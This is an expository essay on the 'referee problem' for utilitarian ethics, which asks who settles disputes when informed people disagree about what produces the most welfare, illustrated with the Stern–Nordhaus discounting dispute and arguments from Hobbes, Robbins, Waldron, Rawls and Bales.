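# Who settles disputes about what produces the most welfare: the referee problem for utilitarian ethics and for AI systems

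## The referee problem and how informed people come to disagree about welfare

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories which hold that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. That claim is called a *welfare standard* in this report. Welfare, or well-being, is whatever makes a life go well for the person living it. Jeremy Bentham first set out the theory systematically in the 1780s, and John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) remains its best-known defence. Economists use a similar standard when they add up the costs and benefits of a dam or a vaccine programme and recommend the option with the largest surplus.

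People who accept a welfare standard can still disagree about what it requires. Two economists who both want the policy that does the most good, and who know the same science, may recommend opposite policies. In a court or a football match, somebody has the job of settling disputes. A *referee* here is a person, group or procedure whose verdict on a disputed welfare judgement people expect one another to accept. The *referee problem* is the objection that a welfare standard needs a referee when informed people disagree, but does not supply one. AI developers face a version of this problem when they train a system on people's judgements of its outputs, because those people also disagree.

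### Mill's umpire

Mill argued for a single moral standard partly because it can resolve conflicts between the rules of ordinary morality. One of his examples is a person who withholds information from a criminal, where honesty conflicts with protecting a possible victim. If each rule has its own authority, Mill wrote, "there is no common umpire entitled to interfere between them". Utilitarianism provides one. It holds that both rules matter because following them generally makes people happier, so when they conflict one can ask which choice would make people happier in the case at hand. Mill granted that this question may be hard to answer, but he thought a difficult standard was better than none.

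That passage is about conflicts between rules, which a person can face alone. A little earlier in the same chapter, Mill discusses conflicts between people. He says that utilitarianism did not introduce moral disagreement into the world, and that it does offer "a tangible and intelligible mode of deciding such differences". Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses*, defend a more guarded version. They write that it may be hard to tell what utilitarianism recommends, because outcomes are hard to predict, but that it is clear in principle how different considerations weigh against each other. They add that this may be less clear for utilitarians who think welfare has several distinct ingredients, since those ingredients then need weighing too.

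The referee problem turns Mill's metaphor round. An umpire in cricket is a person, who raises a finger or does not. Utility is a quantity, and somebody has to judge how much of it each action would produce. If two people judge differently, each can claim to be reporting the umpire's decision. So who speaks for the umpire? Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A welfare standard is meant to settle moral disputes.
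2. Informed people who accept the standard give opposite verdicts on the same action.
3. The standard includes no rule about whose verdict decides between them.
4. So the standard does not settle those disputes.

The argument works only if "settle" has one meaning throughout, and the critic uses it to mean ending a dispute, which takes more than the existence of a right answer. The third step can be checked almost entirely by reading the standard and seeing what it leaves out. Mill does send one kind of question to judges, asking people who have known two pleasures which is better, but that is an addition to the bare standard. The second step is a claim about what informed people do, and Mill thought it mostly false. He called it a "whimsical supposition" that people who agreed on utility as the test of morality would remain without agreement about what is useful. He argued that people have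 had all of history to learn how actions tend to turn out, so nobody needs to work out afresh whether murder and theft make people miserable.

He is surely right about murder and theft. His reply is weaker where there is no such history, and it does not address cases where people agree about how an action will turn out but disagree about how good that outcome is.

The referee problem arises only when at least two sincere, well-informed people disagree about what produces the most welfare. It is not among the nine objections to utilitarianism that Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill discuss, though two of them are similar. The cluelessness objection is that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of an action, which would trouble even a utilitarian living alone on an island. The abusability objection is that people who mistakenly appeal to the greater good may do terrible things. This objection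 would apply even if everyone made the same mistake.

### Where the disagreements come from

Suppose a city can afford only one of two projects. It can open a clinic for adults in chronic pain or replace lead water pipes that slightly impair the development of the children who drink from them. Every member of the council wants the project that produces more welfare, but they could still disagree about which one to choose, for four different reasons.

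The councillors might have a *factual disagreement*, which is a disagreement about what an action will cause. For example, they might disagree about whether the pipes release enough lead to matter, or how many patients the clinic would help. Better evidence could in principle resolve such disagreements. A water survey might settle the question about lead in a month. Other factual questions can be answered only in theory, because the evidence arrives long after the decision.

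A second source is disagreement about what welfare is. A child whom lead has made slightly less able to concentrate may still grow up perfectly cheerful. That child has lost little if welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, as Mill held, but may have lost a lot if welfare includes knowledge or achievement for their own sake. More data about the child would not decide between these views, since both councillors can accept every measurement. I call this an *evaluative disagreement*, meaning a disagreement about what welfare is or how much a given effect on it counts. Some of it remains even among people who accept Mill's definition, because he said that much more was needed to explain what the ideas of pain and pleasure include, and that the theory leaves this partly open.

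Applied work often answers the question implicitly. *Discounting for climate change*, Hilary Greaves's survey of how economists value future benefits, lists some of what plausibly determines how well a person is doing at a given moment: relationships, a sense of purpose, health, education, housing, leisure. The standard economic model replaces this list with the person's consumption of market goods, plus a few things, such as clean air, for which economists can estimate a price. Greaves presents this as a practical simplification, and some simplification is unavoidable, but this one favours whatever economists can price.

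The third source of disagreement is the *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person gains or loses more welfare than another. The council has to weigh relief from pain for a woman of fifty against better concentration for a boy of six. Asking each of them to rate the benefit out of ten does not help much, because her eight may not stand for the same amount of welfare as his. The economist Lionel Robbins denied that any observation could test such comparisons, but evidence clearly bears on some of them. Nobody seriously doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another. How far evidence can settle such comparisons depends partly on what welfare is, so this kind of disagreement is partly factual and partly evaluative.

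Economists have tried to do without interpersonal comparisons of welfare. The Kaldor–Hicks criterion counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. John Broome, a moral philosopher at Oxford, criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for relying on that criterion in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024). In its 2023 estimate of the harm from carbon emissions, the agency valued people's lives by their willingness to pay for them and gave no extra weight to the poor. Broome holds that nobody can truly avoid the comparisons, and he seems right about this case. Rich people can pay more to stay alive than poor people can, so a method based on willingness to pay assigns a larger figure to a rich person's death than to a poor person's, and an analyst who adds up the figures has compared the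 two.

Finally, the councillors may disagree about people who do not exist yet. The new pipes would protect children for sixty years, and most of those children are unborn, so the councillors must decide whether a benefit in sixty years counts as much as the same benefit now. A harder question is how to count people who will exist only if the council acts in a certain way. Broome, in Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change* (2008), raises this question about global warming, which will kill many people before they have children. It is unclear whether the absence of those children is itself bad. Suppose a million people have a welfare level of 50, and a policy would add another million at a level of 30. Total welfare would rise from 50 million to 80 million, while average welfare would fall from 50 to 40. Utilitarians who want the largest total will welcome the policy, those who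 want the highest average will reject it, and no further fact would settle their disagreement. Greaves points out that most models of climate policy avoid the question by assuming that policy does not change the size of the population.

### A real dispute: Stern and Nordhaus on climate policy

In a 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the UK government, the British economist Nicholas Stern recommended strong and immediate action, at an annual cost of about 1% of the world's output. William Nordhaus of Yale University, who had by then studied the subject for three decades, disagreed. In his model, DICE, the best policy was modest controls on emissions that would tighten gradually. Both men took global warming seriously and used the same framework, which the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1928.

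What divided them, for the most part, was discounting. Money spent on cutting emissions costs people now, and most of the benefit comes a century or two later, so an economist needs a way to compare a dollar's worth of goods at one date with a dollar's worth at another. The *discount rate*, r, is the yearly rate at which the value of future goods falls as their date recedes. In Ramsey's framework the formula is

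r = δ + ηg

The growth rate, g, is how fast consumption per person rises each year. δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which the analyst discounts future welfare itself, regardless of how rich the people enjoying it are. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the person receiving it gets richer. If someone's consumption doubles, a further dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

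If consumption grows at rate g for t years, it is multiplied by e^(gt), so the welfare from an extra dollar is multiplied by e^(−ηgt). Discounting that welfare at rate δ for t years multiplies it by e^(−δt). Multiplying the last two factors gives e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the dollar's value declines at the constant rate δ + ηg, as in the formula.

Stern's central case has δ at 0.1% a year and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3%, that gives 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. Nordhaus's figures are roughly 1.5% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth, so 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%, the baseline rate that a Cato Institute paper on valuing the future attributes to him. (Broome, in Scientific American, rounds it to 6%.)

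Suppose today's emissions will cause $1 million of damage in exactly 100 years, and preventing that damage would cost $50,000 today. With continuous compounding, preventing it is worth about $247,000 now at Stern's rate and about $4,100 at Nordhaus's. The spending therefore returns nearly five times its cost at Stern's rate, but more than 90% of it is wasted at Nordhaus's. Compounding once a year gives $249,000 and $4,700, which leads to the same conclusions.

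The result depends on whether the discount rate r is above or below about 3%, the rate at which $1 million in a century is worth $50,000 today. Substituting Nordhaus's inputs into Stern's calculation a few at a time shows how much each group changes the result.

| Inputs | δ | η | g | r | Value today | Spend $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 | Yes |
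| Stern's, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $61,000 | Yes |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $67,000 | Yes |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's g | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $122,000 | Yes |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's η and g | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $17,000 | No |
| Nordhaus's | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 | No |

In this example, no one of Nordhaus's inputs is enough to reverse Stern's verdict, but any two are. This makes it hard to trace their disagreement to a single question.

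Of the three inputs, only g is plainly factual. It is a forecast, and by 2106 people will know from the evidence whose forecast was closer, though that will be a century too late for the decision.

δ is mostly evaluative. A person who holds that the date of a harm makes no difference to its badness will set it close to zero. Stern's 0.1% is there to allow for the chance that humanity dies out and leaves nobody to benefit, so it is a guess about a fact, added to an ethical view. Anything much higher gives future people's welfare less weight because they live later. Broome's illustration is the death of a ten-year-old a hundred years from now, which on such a view matters less than the death of a ten-year-old today.

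The hardest input to classify is η, because analysts use it to represent two different things. The first is how much less extra goods do for people who already have plenty, as when a second bathroom improves a life less than the first. This is a question about the effects of goods on people, although answering it requires comparing the welfare of someone alive now with that of a richer stranger in 2106. The second is a moral claim, which prioritarians accept and utilitarians deny, that a given gain in welfare matters less when it goes to someone better off. Two analysts could therefore both write η = 2, one because of how quickly they think the benefit of extra goods declines and the other because they think justice gives more weight to gains for the worse off.

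### Is it a disagreement within the welfare standard?

Someone who thinks a welfare standard can settle disputes could fairly reply that the standard counts everyone equally, so Nordhaus abandons it if he gives less weight to the welfare of people born later. His dispute with Stern would then not be a case of two people accepting the standard and reaching opposite verdicts. Some defenders of discounting concede that it doesn't count everyone equally. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (Beckerman and Hepburn, 2007) appeals to "agent-relative" ethics, which is not strictly impartial because it holds that people may rightly care more about those close to them, and traces the idea to David Hume.

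The reply resolves the disagreement about δ but not the rest. Two people can both set δ at 0.1% and expect growth of 2%, but if one sets η at 1 and the other at 2, the first values the prevented damage at $122,000 and the second at $17,000. They still disagree about the $50,000, even though both count everyone's welfare equally.

Partha Dasgupta was a real critic in nearly this position. In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), he accepted Stern's δ but called his η "deeply unsatisfactory". He imagined an economy in which investment reliably returns 4% a year. With δ at 0.1% and η at 1, the formula is satisfied when consumption grows at 3.9% a year, and to keep up that growth the present generation must save 3.9/4 of its income, or 97.5%. Britain at the time saved about 15%. Dasgupta thought the result absurd and concluded that η = 1 gives too little weight to the fact that later generations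 will be richer. The economy in the example is very simple and has no risk, so the calculation does not fix the right value of η. (An η of 2 would still require saving nearly 49%.) But it does give someone who shares Stern's concern for the future a serious reason to reject one of his two ethical numbers.

Dasgupta did not conclude that Stern had recommended too much spending. A higher η can support either less spending or more, since it also gives more weight to people who turn out poor. Suppose there is some chance that warming makes the world poorer, so that consumption shrinks by 0.5% a year for a century. Someone with δ at 0.1% and η at 2 then has a discount rate of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9%, which makes $1 million of damage in 100 years worth about $2.5 million today. If the alternative is growth of 2%, a chance of only about 1.4% of this bad future brings the expected value back above $50,000.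 The choice of η, which is a value judgment, can therefore make a tiny difference in a factual estimate decisive. Two people who agree completely about η can reach different conclusions about spending because one thinks a disaster has a 1% chance and the other thinks it has a 2% chance.

According to the Cato Institute paper, Nordhaus attributed his disagreement with Stern to the discount rate and denied that it reflected different views of the science or the modelling. In the abstract of *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argues that Stern's conclusions depend "decisively" on a near-zero time discount rate combined with a specific utility function, which includes η. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) also traced Stern's formal case mainly to a very low discount rate, but added that economists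 are much less sure than they suppose about which rate to use for climate change.

Dasgupta obtained figures from Nordhaus that allow a rough check of the diagnosis that discounting drove the dispute. They come from an earlier version of DICE, which set η at 1, as Stern did, and started δ at 3%. That version estimated the damage from one more ton of carbon at $13, against Stern's $310. Using Stern's δ in DICE raised its estimate to about $150. Changing one ethical number thus multiplied the estimate by more than eleven, and the remaining gap, a factor of about two, must come from other differences between the models. When a slightly more alarming assumption about the worst case was also added, the DICE estimate rose to $400, above Stern's. The diagnosis is broadly correct, though beliefs about catastrophe could also change the estimate substantially.

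### Reading the rate off the market

Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would match the returns investors actually earn, and he would not describe the values as ethical commitments. This explains why both could change between versions of DICE, δ from 3% to 1.5% and η from 1 to 2, while the discount rate they imply at 2% growth only rose from 5% to 5.5%. If his method is sound, much of what looks like a value judgment is something an economist can observe.

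If $50,000 is invested at 5.5%, it grows to about $12 million in a century. People facing $1 million of damage in 2106 would rather have the $12 million, and a utilitarian who counts them equally should want them to have it. Dasgupta reports a similar argument from Nordhaus and others, who thought it fairer and more efficient to build up capital first and pay for climate measures later. But the argument assumes that somebody will invest the money and leave the proceeds alone for a hundred years, and that returns will hold up on a hotter planet. If people today would spend the $50,000 on themselves instead of preventing the damage, the fund will not exist. Stern's supporters and critics can disagree about which alternative to prevention is realistic, and that is a factual disagreement about what people will do with money.

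Market prices are a poor guide to what future welfare is worth. Broome argues in Scientific American that they reveal people's tastes, which affect the relative value of apples and oranges but not the value of someone else's well-being. People's saving also reflects impatience as well as judgement. Few people believe that their happiness at seventy matters less than their happiness at thirty, but many save as if they did. In *Philosophy protects the climate*, Broome (2025) adds that future generations do not trade in today's markets, so a discount rate taken from those markets leaves out the preferences of the people with most at stake. He writes that it is still common, especially in the United States, to think economics can stay independent of ethics, though many economists side with Stern in rejecting this view.

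Stern's critics also defended the market rate on political grounds. They accused him of imposing his own ethics on the public, and argued that using market rates was democratic because it left the ethical judgement to ordinary people. Broome answered that they had misunderstood democracy, which needs argument as well as votes. He thought economists should work out the theory, defend their ethical positions and make recommendations, and the public should then decide. Economists have since taken a third approach and surveyed specialists in discounting about the rates they favour. Savers, voters and specialists would probably not choose the same η. All three groups could fully endorse the welfare standard, but it doesn't determine which of them should set η.

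## The critics' case: without an authoritative judge the standard settles nothing

Nothing in the welfare standard determines whether savers, voters or specialists should choose η. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a similar problem arises whenever people dispute what reason requires. He described reasoning as adding and subtracting the consequences of words, as a clerk adds and subtracts sums of money. In his view, arithmetic is infallible, but even the most practised people make mistakes in it. A sum is not correct just because a clever person calculated it or a great many people unanimously approved it.

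Suppose two business partners disagree about what one owes the other, and each has added up the accounts and is sure of his result. Hobbes says they must agree on an arbitrator and let his reason stand for right reason, or else their controversy "must either come to blows, or be undecided". A partner who insists on going by right reason itself, instead of anybody's opinion, can only report his own calculation of what it requires, so he is in effect proposing himself as the judge. Hobbes compares such people to a card player who, once trumps are turned up, insists on treating as trumps whichever suit he holds most of.

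The same thing happens if "right reason" becomes "the greatest welfare". When one councillor favours the clinic and another favours the water pipes, neither can settle the dispute by saying that the council should do whatever produces the most welfare, because both believe they are recommending that. This objection is stronger than the complaint that welfare is hard to calculate. Better data and faster computers would weaken that complaint, and Mill's appeal to past experience answers much of it. But Hobbes's example is a sum that any competent clerk could do. The quarrel arises because two people each claim to have done it correctly, which can happen however easy the sum is.

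Hobbes does exaggerate the need for an arbitrator in arithmetic. Later in the same chapter he asks who is so stupid as to make a mistake in geometry and persist in it once someone points it out. The partners could go through the ledger line by line and find the slip without an arbitrator, because they agree about what counts as a slip. Hobbes thought moral words were different. He wrote that one man calls cruelty what another calls justice, and that such names "can never be true grounds of any ratiocination".

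His argument is therefore most convincing where the parties share no way of exposing a mistake. The councillors have nothing like the ledger to check when they disagree about values. Hobbes's remedy also requires the parties to choose an arbitrator "by their own accord", which leaves open who picks one if they cannot agree.

### Robbins and the Brahmin

In the early 1930s most English economists believed that their science supported redistribution. They started from the law of diminishing marginal utility, according to which the more a person has of something, the less he values a little more of it. They inferred that an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, so moving money from the rich to the poor would raise total welfare, as long as it did not reduce production much.

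Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted the law of diminishing marginal utility for one person but rejected using it to compare two people. I may value my tenth loaf less than my first, but that is no evidence of how my tenth compares with your first. Stern made this kind of comparison between people when he set η, the elasticity of marginal utility.

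Robbins explained the difference with two disagreements. If two economists disagree about whether a man, A, prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help if both men claim to be more satisfied. Neither man can measure the other's satisfaction by introspection, and a test of their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". So if someone from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, he wrote, "we could not refute him".

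In 1938 Robbins gave the source of this example, a story he thought he had read in the works of the jurist Henry Maine. An official in India was explaining Bentham's system to a Brahmin, a member of the highest caste. The Brahmin replied that it could not possibly be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, and wrote that political calculations which do not treat people as equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting". But he could not show that the Brahmin was wrong by the methods that settle other disputes in the social sciences.

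In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it was more sensitive in the same ratio "in all directions". Multiplying all of a person's satisfactions by ten changes none of their choices, since someone who prefers 30 units to 20 also prefers 300 to 200. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) opens its history of the subject with Jevons's passage.

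Suppose two officials have one meal to give away. The first assumes that everyone has the same capacity for happiness, and estimates that the meal would give a hungry untouchable 20 units of welfare and a well-fed Brahmin 4. The second believes the Brahmin's claim to have ten times the untouchable's capacity for happiness, and so raises the Brahmin's figure from 4 to 40.

| | Untouchable gains | Brahmin gains | Who gets the meal? |
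|---|---|---|---|
| Equal capacity | 20 | 4 | The untouchable |
| Brahmin has ten times the capacity | 20 | 40 | The Brahmin |

The officials expect the two men to behave in the same ways, so no observation of their behaviour favours either official. The rule that everyone's welfare counts equally does not settle the dispute either, because the second official gives a unit of the untouchable's welfare the same weight as a unit of the Brahmin's but thinks the Brahmin would gain more units. If Robbins is right, the officials could calculate perfectly and still disagree.

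### Untestable, or nothing to be right about

People have concluded from Robbins's argument either that nobody can test whether the Brahmin is right or that there is nothing for him to be right or wrong about. The second conclusion is far more damaging to a welfare standard, because it would mean that "the most welfare" often refers to nothing.

Robbins drew only the first conclusion. The philosopher Hilary Putnam later wrote that Robbins had persuaded the whole economics profession that such comparisons were "meaningless". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* corrects Putnam with passages from Robbins's 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. There Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and said that economists should go on making comparisons. He asked only that they state their assumption by saying that *if* people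 have equal capacities for satisfaction, then a certain policy raises welfare. He also called the dispute's practical implications very slender.

They are slender only among people who make the same assumption. Robbins said that the justification for assuming equal capacity was "more ethical than scientific", which concedes a good deal to the critic. Ranking people by caste would be revolting, and that is an excellent reason to refuse to do it, but it is not evidence that the untouchable and the Brahmin feel equally. The welfare standard depends on how much each of them would actually gain. If Robbins is right, economists settle the matter by adding a moral rule to the standard, and somebody has to choose the rule.

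The second conclusion does not follow from the first. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained why in "Utilitarianism", an essay written in about 1937. He held that a person can understand the claim that Smith is happier than Jones without being able to inspect either man's mind. We must understand a claim before we can suspect that it is impossible to demonstrate. Berlin imagined that telepathy might one day provide a test, but he denied that the claim is about what a telepath would find.

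He nevertheless thought the greatest happiness principle was meaningless, for another reason. He argued that pleasure is like heat, not length. The difference between ten feet and eight feet is itself a length, but the difference between a hot object and a hotter one is not a heat. Similarly, people can rank pleasures, and perhaps match one person's ranking with another's, but they cannot add pleasures together. I can ask whether I am happier than Smith, but not whether I am happier than Smith and Jones combined. Almost every public decision affects many people by different amounts, so utilitarians would have very little to say if he were right.

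Bentham had similar doubts. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him as saying that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" as add one man's happiness to another's. Bentham still added them, because he thought political reasoning would come to a standstill otherwise.

Berlin is right that ranking pleasures does not by itself let us add them up. But people seem to know more than the ranking. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gives the example of being bitten by a harmless ant and being thrown into a pool of boiling water. Everyone would say that the difference between the bite and the boiling water is much larger than the difference between no harm and the bite, so they are judging the sizes of the differences as well as the order. Ng has also proposed a way to count such differences.

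### Counting noticeable differences

Ng's case against Robbins starts from the fact that people compare one another's welfare all the time. In the household that the economist Philip Wicksteed described in 1910, a mother shares out milk and cream by judging whose want is most important. Levy and Peart point out that Wicksteed, like Jevons, doubted that science could establish such comparisons, yet the people in his examples make them without difficulty. They also find out when they have got one wrong. A mother who thinks her son is hungrier than his sister may discover that she was mistaken when he leaves half his supper and his sister asks for more.

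Robbins knew that people compare one another's welfare, but he argued that their assumptions vary so much across times and places that the assumptions must be conventions. But people have also disagreed about what causes disease, and that did not make the causes of disease a matter of convention. His demand for a refutation is also too strict. By that standard, nobody can refute the suggestion that other people feel nothing, yet Robbins was willing to take A's word about A's own preferences. The Brahmin and the untouchable have the same kind of brain and flinch at the same burns. A tenfold difference in capacity for happiness that follows caste and shows up in nothing else is a very poor hypothesis, even if nobody can disprove it.

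That answers the Brahmin's claim, but it helps much less with small differences. We cannot tell from shared anatomy whether pain relief benefits one patient 1.3 times as much as another, and a ratio of that size could easily decide a close case.

In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), Ng argues that economists are wrong to prefer ordinal measures, which only rank outcomes, to cardinal ones, which also show how far apart the outcomes are. His unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Someone who likes two spoons of sugar in her coffee can tell two from one and a half, but not from 1.9999. The economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that these smallest perceivable increases are equal for everybody, and called this a first principle "incapable of proof".

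Ng tried to derive it from a more modest principle, that one outcome is better than another if at least half the people prefer it and nobody else perceives enough of a difference to prefer the other. (He adds a small condition when the number of people is odd.) In an example with four people, A, B, C and D, one unit is the largest change that a person fails to notice.

1. Give A and B one unit each, and take one unit each from C and D. If the gains were a hair larger, A and B would notice them and the change would be an improvement. If the losses were a hair larger, C and D would notice those and it would be a change for the worse. So at exactly one unit the change is neutral.
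2. Now give A and C one unit each, and take one unit each from B and D. This is neutral for the same reason.
3. B and C are back where they started, A has gained two units, and D has lost two. Overall welfare has not changed.

A and D could be any two people, so a unit must count the same whoever has it. Adding up the units then gives total welfare, with no need to look inside anyone's mind.

The derivation assumes that tiny changes in individual happiness make only tiny changes to the total. Its moral assumption is more controversial: a gain that half the people notice always outweighs a loss that the other half do not. The Brahmin has no reason to accept this. Suppose an experimenter finds that the meal would move the untouchable up 20 noticeable steps and the Brahmin up 4. The Brahmin can reply that each of his steps contains ten times as much happiness, so his 4 steps equal 40 of the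 untouchable's. The count refutes him only if he accepts the moral assumption, which he will reject. Ng's method can test a different claim, that the Brahmin experiences ten times as many distinct grades of happiness.

Counting noticeable steps can also give odd results. If a trained wine taster notices twice as many steps as I do between a bad bottle and a good one, the improvement counts for twice as much when she drinks the good one. She may enjoy the improvement twice as much, or she may only be better at telling wines apart. Berlin rejected Edgeworth's units altogether because he thought that steps on a scale of pleasure mark positions, not amounts. Ng has shown that comparisons of welfare can follow a definite procedure, but informed people can still disagree about whether to adopt it.

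### Waldron: a truth that nobody can certify

Suppose Robbins's critics are right that every comparison of welfare has a correct answer. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that this would help much less than it seems to. His 1992 essay *The Irrelevance of Moral Objectivity* is about judges who base their decisions on moral judgements. Opponents of this practice complain that such judges impose their personal values on everyone else. Moral realists, who believe that moral claims can be objectively true, reply that a judge may be reporting a moral fact instead of a preference. Waldron answers that judges disagree about what the moral facts are, and each can act only on what he or she believes them to be. The losing party is therefore subject to one judge's opinion whether or not moral facts exist.

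Scientists disagree too, but Waldron thinks they largely agree on what would settle their disputes. Two chemists who dispute the composition of a powder can usually agree on a test. Moral realists disagree both about what the moral facts are and about how to find them. One relies on intuition and another on scripture, and neither accepts the other's method as a test. Waldron went on to defend majority decision as a fair way to act despite such disagreement.

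People who share a welfare standard are better placed than Waldron's judges because they agree about what to measure, but they still disagree about how to measure it. Binmore says there are at least as many views about how to compare people's welfare as there are writers on the subject. In the dispute over Stern's review, the two sides had a partly shared method, since Stern's supporters could recognise Dasgupta's argument about saving as relevant. That method gave people a reason to reject some values but did not determine which one to accept.

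Waldron's argument applies even if one side has already found the right answer, whereas the complaint that welfare is hard to calculate suggests that people are too ignorant to find it. If Stern's η had been exactly right, Dasgupta would still have had no way to recognise this, and Stern's confidence would have looked to him the same as that of someone who was wrong.

### Rawls: principles that citizens can check

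John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) became the most influential modern alternative to utilitarianism, held that principles must be public to serve as the shared basis of a society. In what he called a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that everyone else does. Citizens can also see that their main institutions satisfy those principles, so they can appeal to the principles when they have a complaint.

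He doubted that a principle of maximising welfare could do this job. He wrote that estimates of welfare are so rough that different people may find deeply conflicting opinions plausible. Some will claim that one group's gains from a policy outweigh another group's losses, others will deny it, and nobody can say how to resolve the disagreement. Powerful people can then advance their own interests, and nobody can show that they have gone too far. A government that cuts taxes on the rich can always claim that the benefits outweigh the losses, and a poor family has no figures to dispute the claim.

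Rawls's objection would hold even if officials could compare people's welfare perfectly, and he did not claim that such comparisons are impossible. Suppose the treasury owned a machine that measured everyone's happiness correctly, but no one outside the treasury could inspect it. Citizens would still have to take the treasury's word that the tax system was just, which Rawls's publicity requirement does not allow.

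Rawls's own principles compare people by their shares of what he called primary goods, such as basic liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. These shares are easier to check than welfare, but equal shares can hide large differences in it. Amartya Sen objected that a disabled person may need far more income than others to live equally well. Informed people can also disagree about what Rawls's principles require. He allowed economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, and economists who have studied the question disagree about whether lower taxes on the rich do that. His requirement of public demonstration applies to a society's basic institutions, so a woman deciding which charity to support doesn't have to show anyone that she chose the best one.

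### Which premise each critic supports

Rawls supports the premise that a welfare standard is meant to settle disputes, at least when a society uses it to justify its institutions to its members. Robbins supports the premise that informed people who accept the standard can still reach opposite verdicts, and Hobbes supports the premise that the standard does not specify whose verdict decides. Waldron defends the inference from these premises to the conclusion, since he denies that the existence of a right answer settles anything between people who cannot agree on how to find it. Only Robbins relies on doubts about whether anyone can compare two people's welfare, so a utilitarian who answers him with Ng's units still has to answer the other three.

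## The reply that a moral standard needs no referee

A utilitarian can accept nearly everything Hobbes and Waldron say about disputes and still deny that it damages utilitarianism. If two surveyors get different heights for the same mountain, nobody concludes that the mountain has no height. Likewise, if two councillors disagree about whether the clinic or the water pipes would produce more welfare, their disagreement is no reason to think that neither would, or that welfare is the wrong aim. On this view, the critics expect a moral standard to settle disputes as a court does, but a standard only has to be true, and people can go on arguing about what it requires.

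### A right action that nobody can show to be right

Suppose a lifeboat crew receives distress calls from two boats at opposite ends of a bay and has time to reach only one before both sink. The crew goes north and saves three people. The southern boat sinks with everyone aboard, and no record of its passengers survives. Suppose it was carrying two people, and that all five would have had equally good lives if rescued. Then going north produced the most welfare, and if the welfare standard is correct, it was the right thing to do. Nobody will ever be able to show this. At the inquiry, one of the crew may insist that the southern boat carried more people, and no evidence will prove him wrong, but his opinion doesn't change how many people were on it.

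A *criterion of rightness* is what makes an action right, whether or not anyone can tell. A *decision procedure* is a method people use to decide what to do. In the example, the number of people on each boat is relevant to the criterion, while listening to the radio and looking through binoculars are parts of a decision procedure.

In *Act-utilitarianism* (1971), the philosopher R. Eugene Bales argued that several objections to utilitarianism fail because they confuse a standard of right action with a procedure for deciding what to do. He described the objections in detail in a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). One is that a person who stops to compare the consequences of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has, in effect, chosen to leave him. Another is that calculating is itself an action, so before choosing between A and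 B, I must decide whether to spend time calculating, and before that whether to spend time on *that* decision, and so on forever. A third comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who imagined a Frenchman living in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that most people will comply, so using a little extra gas will make him more comfortable without affecting the war. If everyone reasoned this way, the war would be lost.

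Bales thought these objections showed, at most, that estimating and comparing consequences is a bad way to make decisions. They do not show that anything other than consequences makes actions right. The objectors seem to assume that consequences do make actions right, since they fault calculation for letting the man drown and the war go badly. Bales compared them to someone who rejects Newton's laws because a person in a burning building would burn to death if he stopped to work out whether he could survive the jump.

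Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, made a similar distinction within consequentialism, the wider family of views that judge actions by how much good they produce. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living in whatever way actually does the most good, but favors no particular method of deciding. She trains herself to act fast in emergencies. She avoids the endless regress by forming habits about how long to think, because it is often best not to raise the question at all. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views of this kind indirect utilitarianism.

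Bales and Railton were mainly concerned with how a person should deliberate, but their distinction extends easily to disputes. The question of who decides when people disagree is about decision procedures, and a criterion of rightness does not answer it, just as the definition of a metre does not specify who should do the measuring. The critic's third premise, that the welfare standard contains no rule about whose verdict decides, is therefore true but is no objection to the standard.

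That seems right, but a standard can be true and still be useless. Bales gave the example that an action is right if and only if it has the property of rightness, which is true but helps nobody decide what to do. He thought utilitarianism did better because a person who accepts it at least knows what to look for, and can test rules of thumb and public policies by whether they lead to more right actions. The lifeboat crew, for example, knows to consider the number of passengers and not the colour of the hull. But people who disagree about which actions are right will often disagree about which rules lead to more of them. If a utilitarian tells a council to use whichever decision procedure works best, its members may disagree about which one that is.

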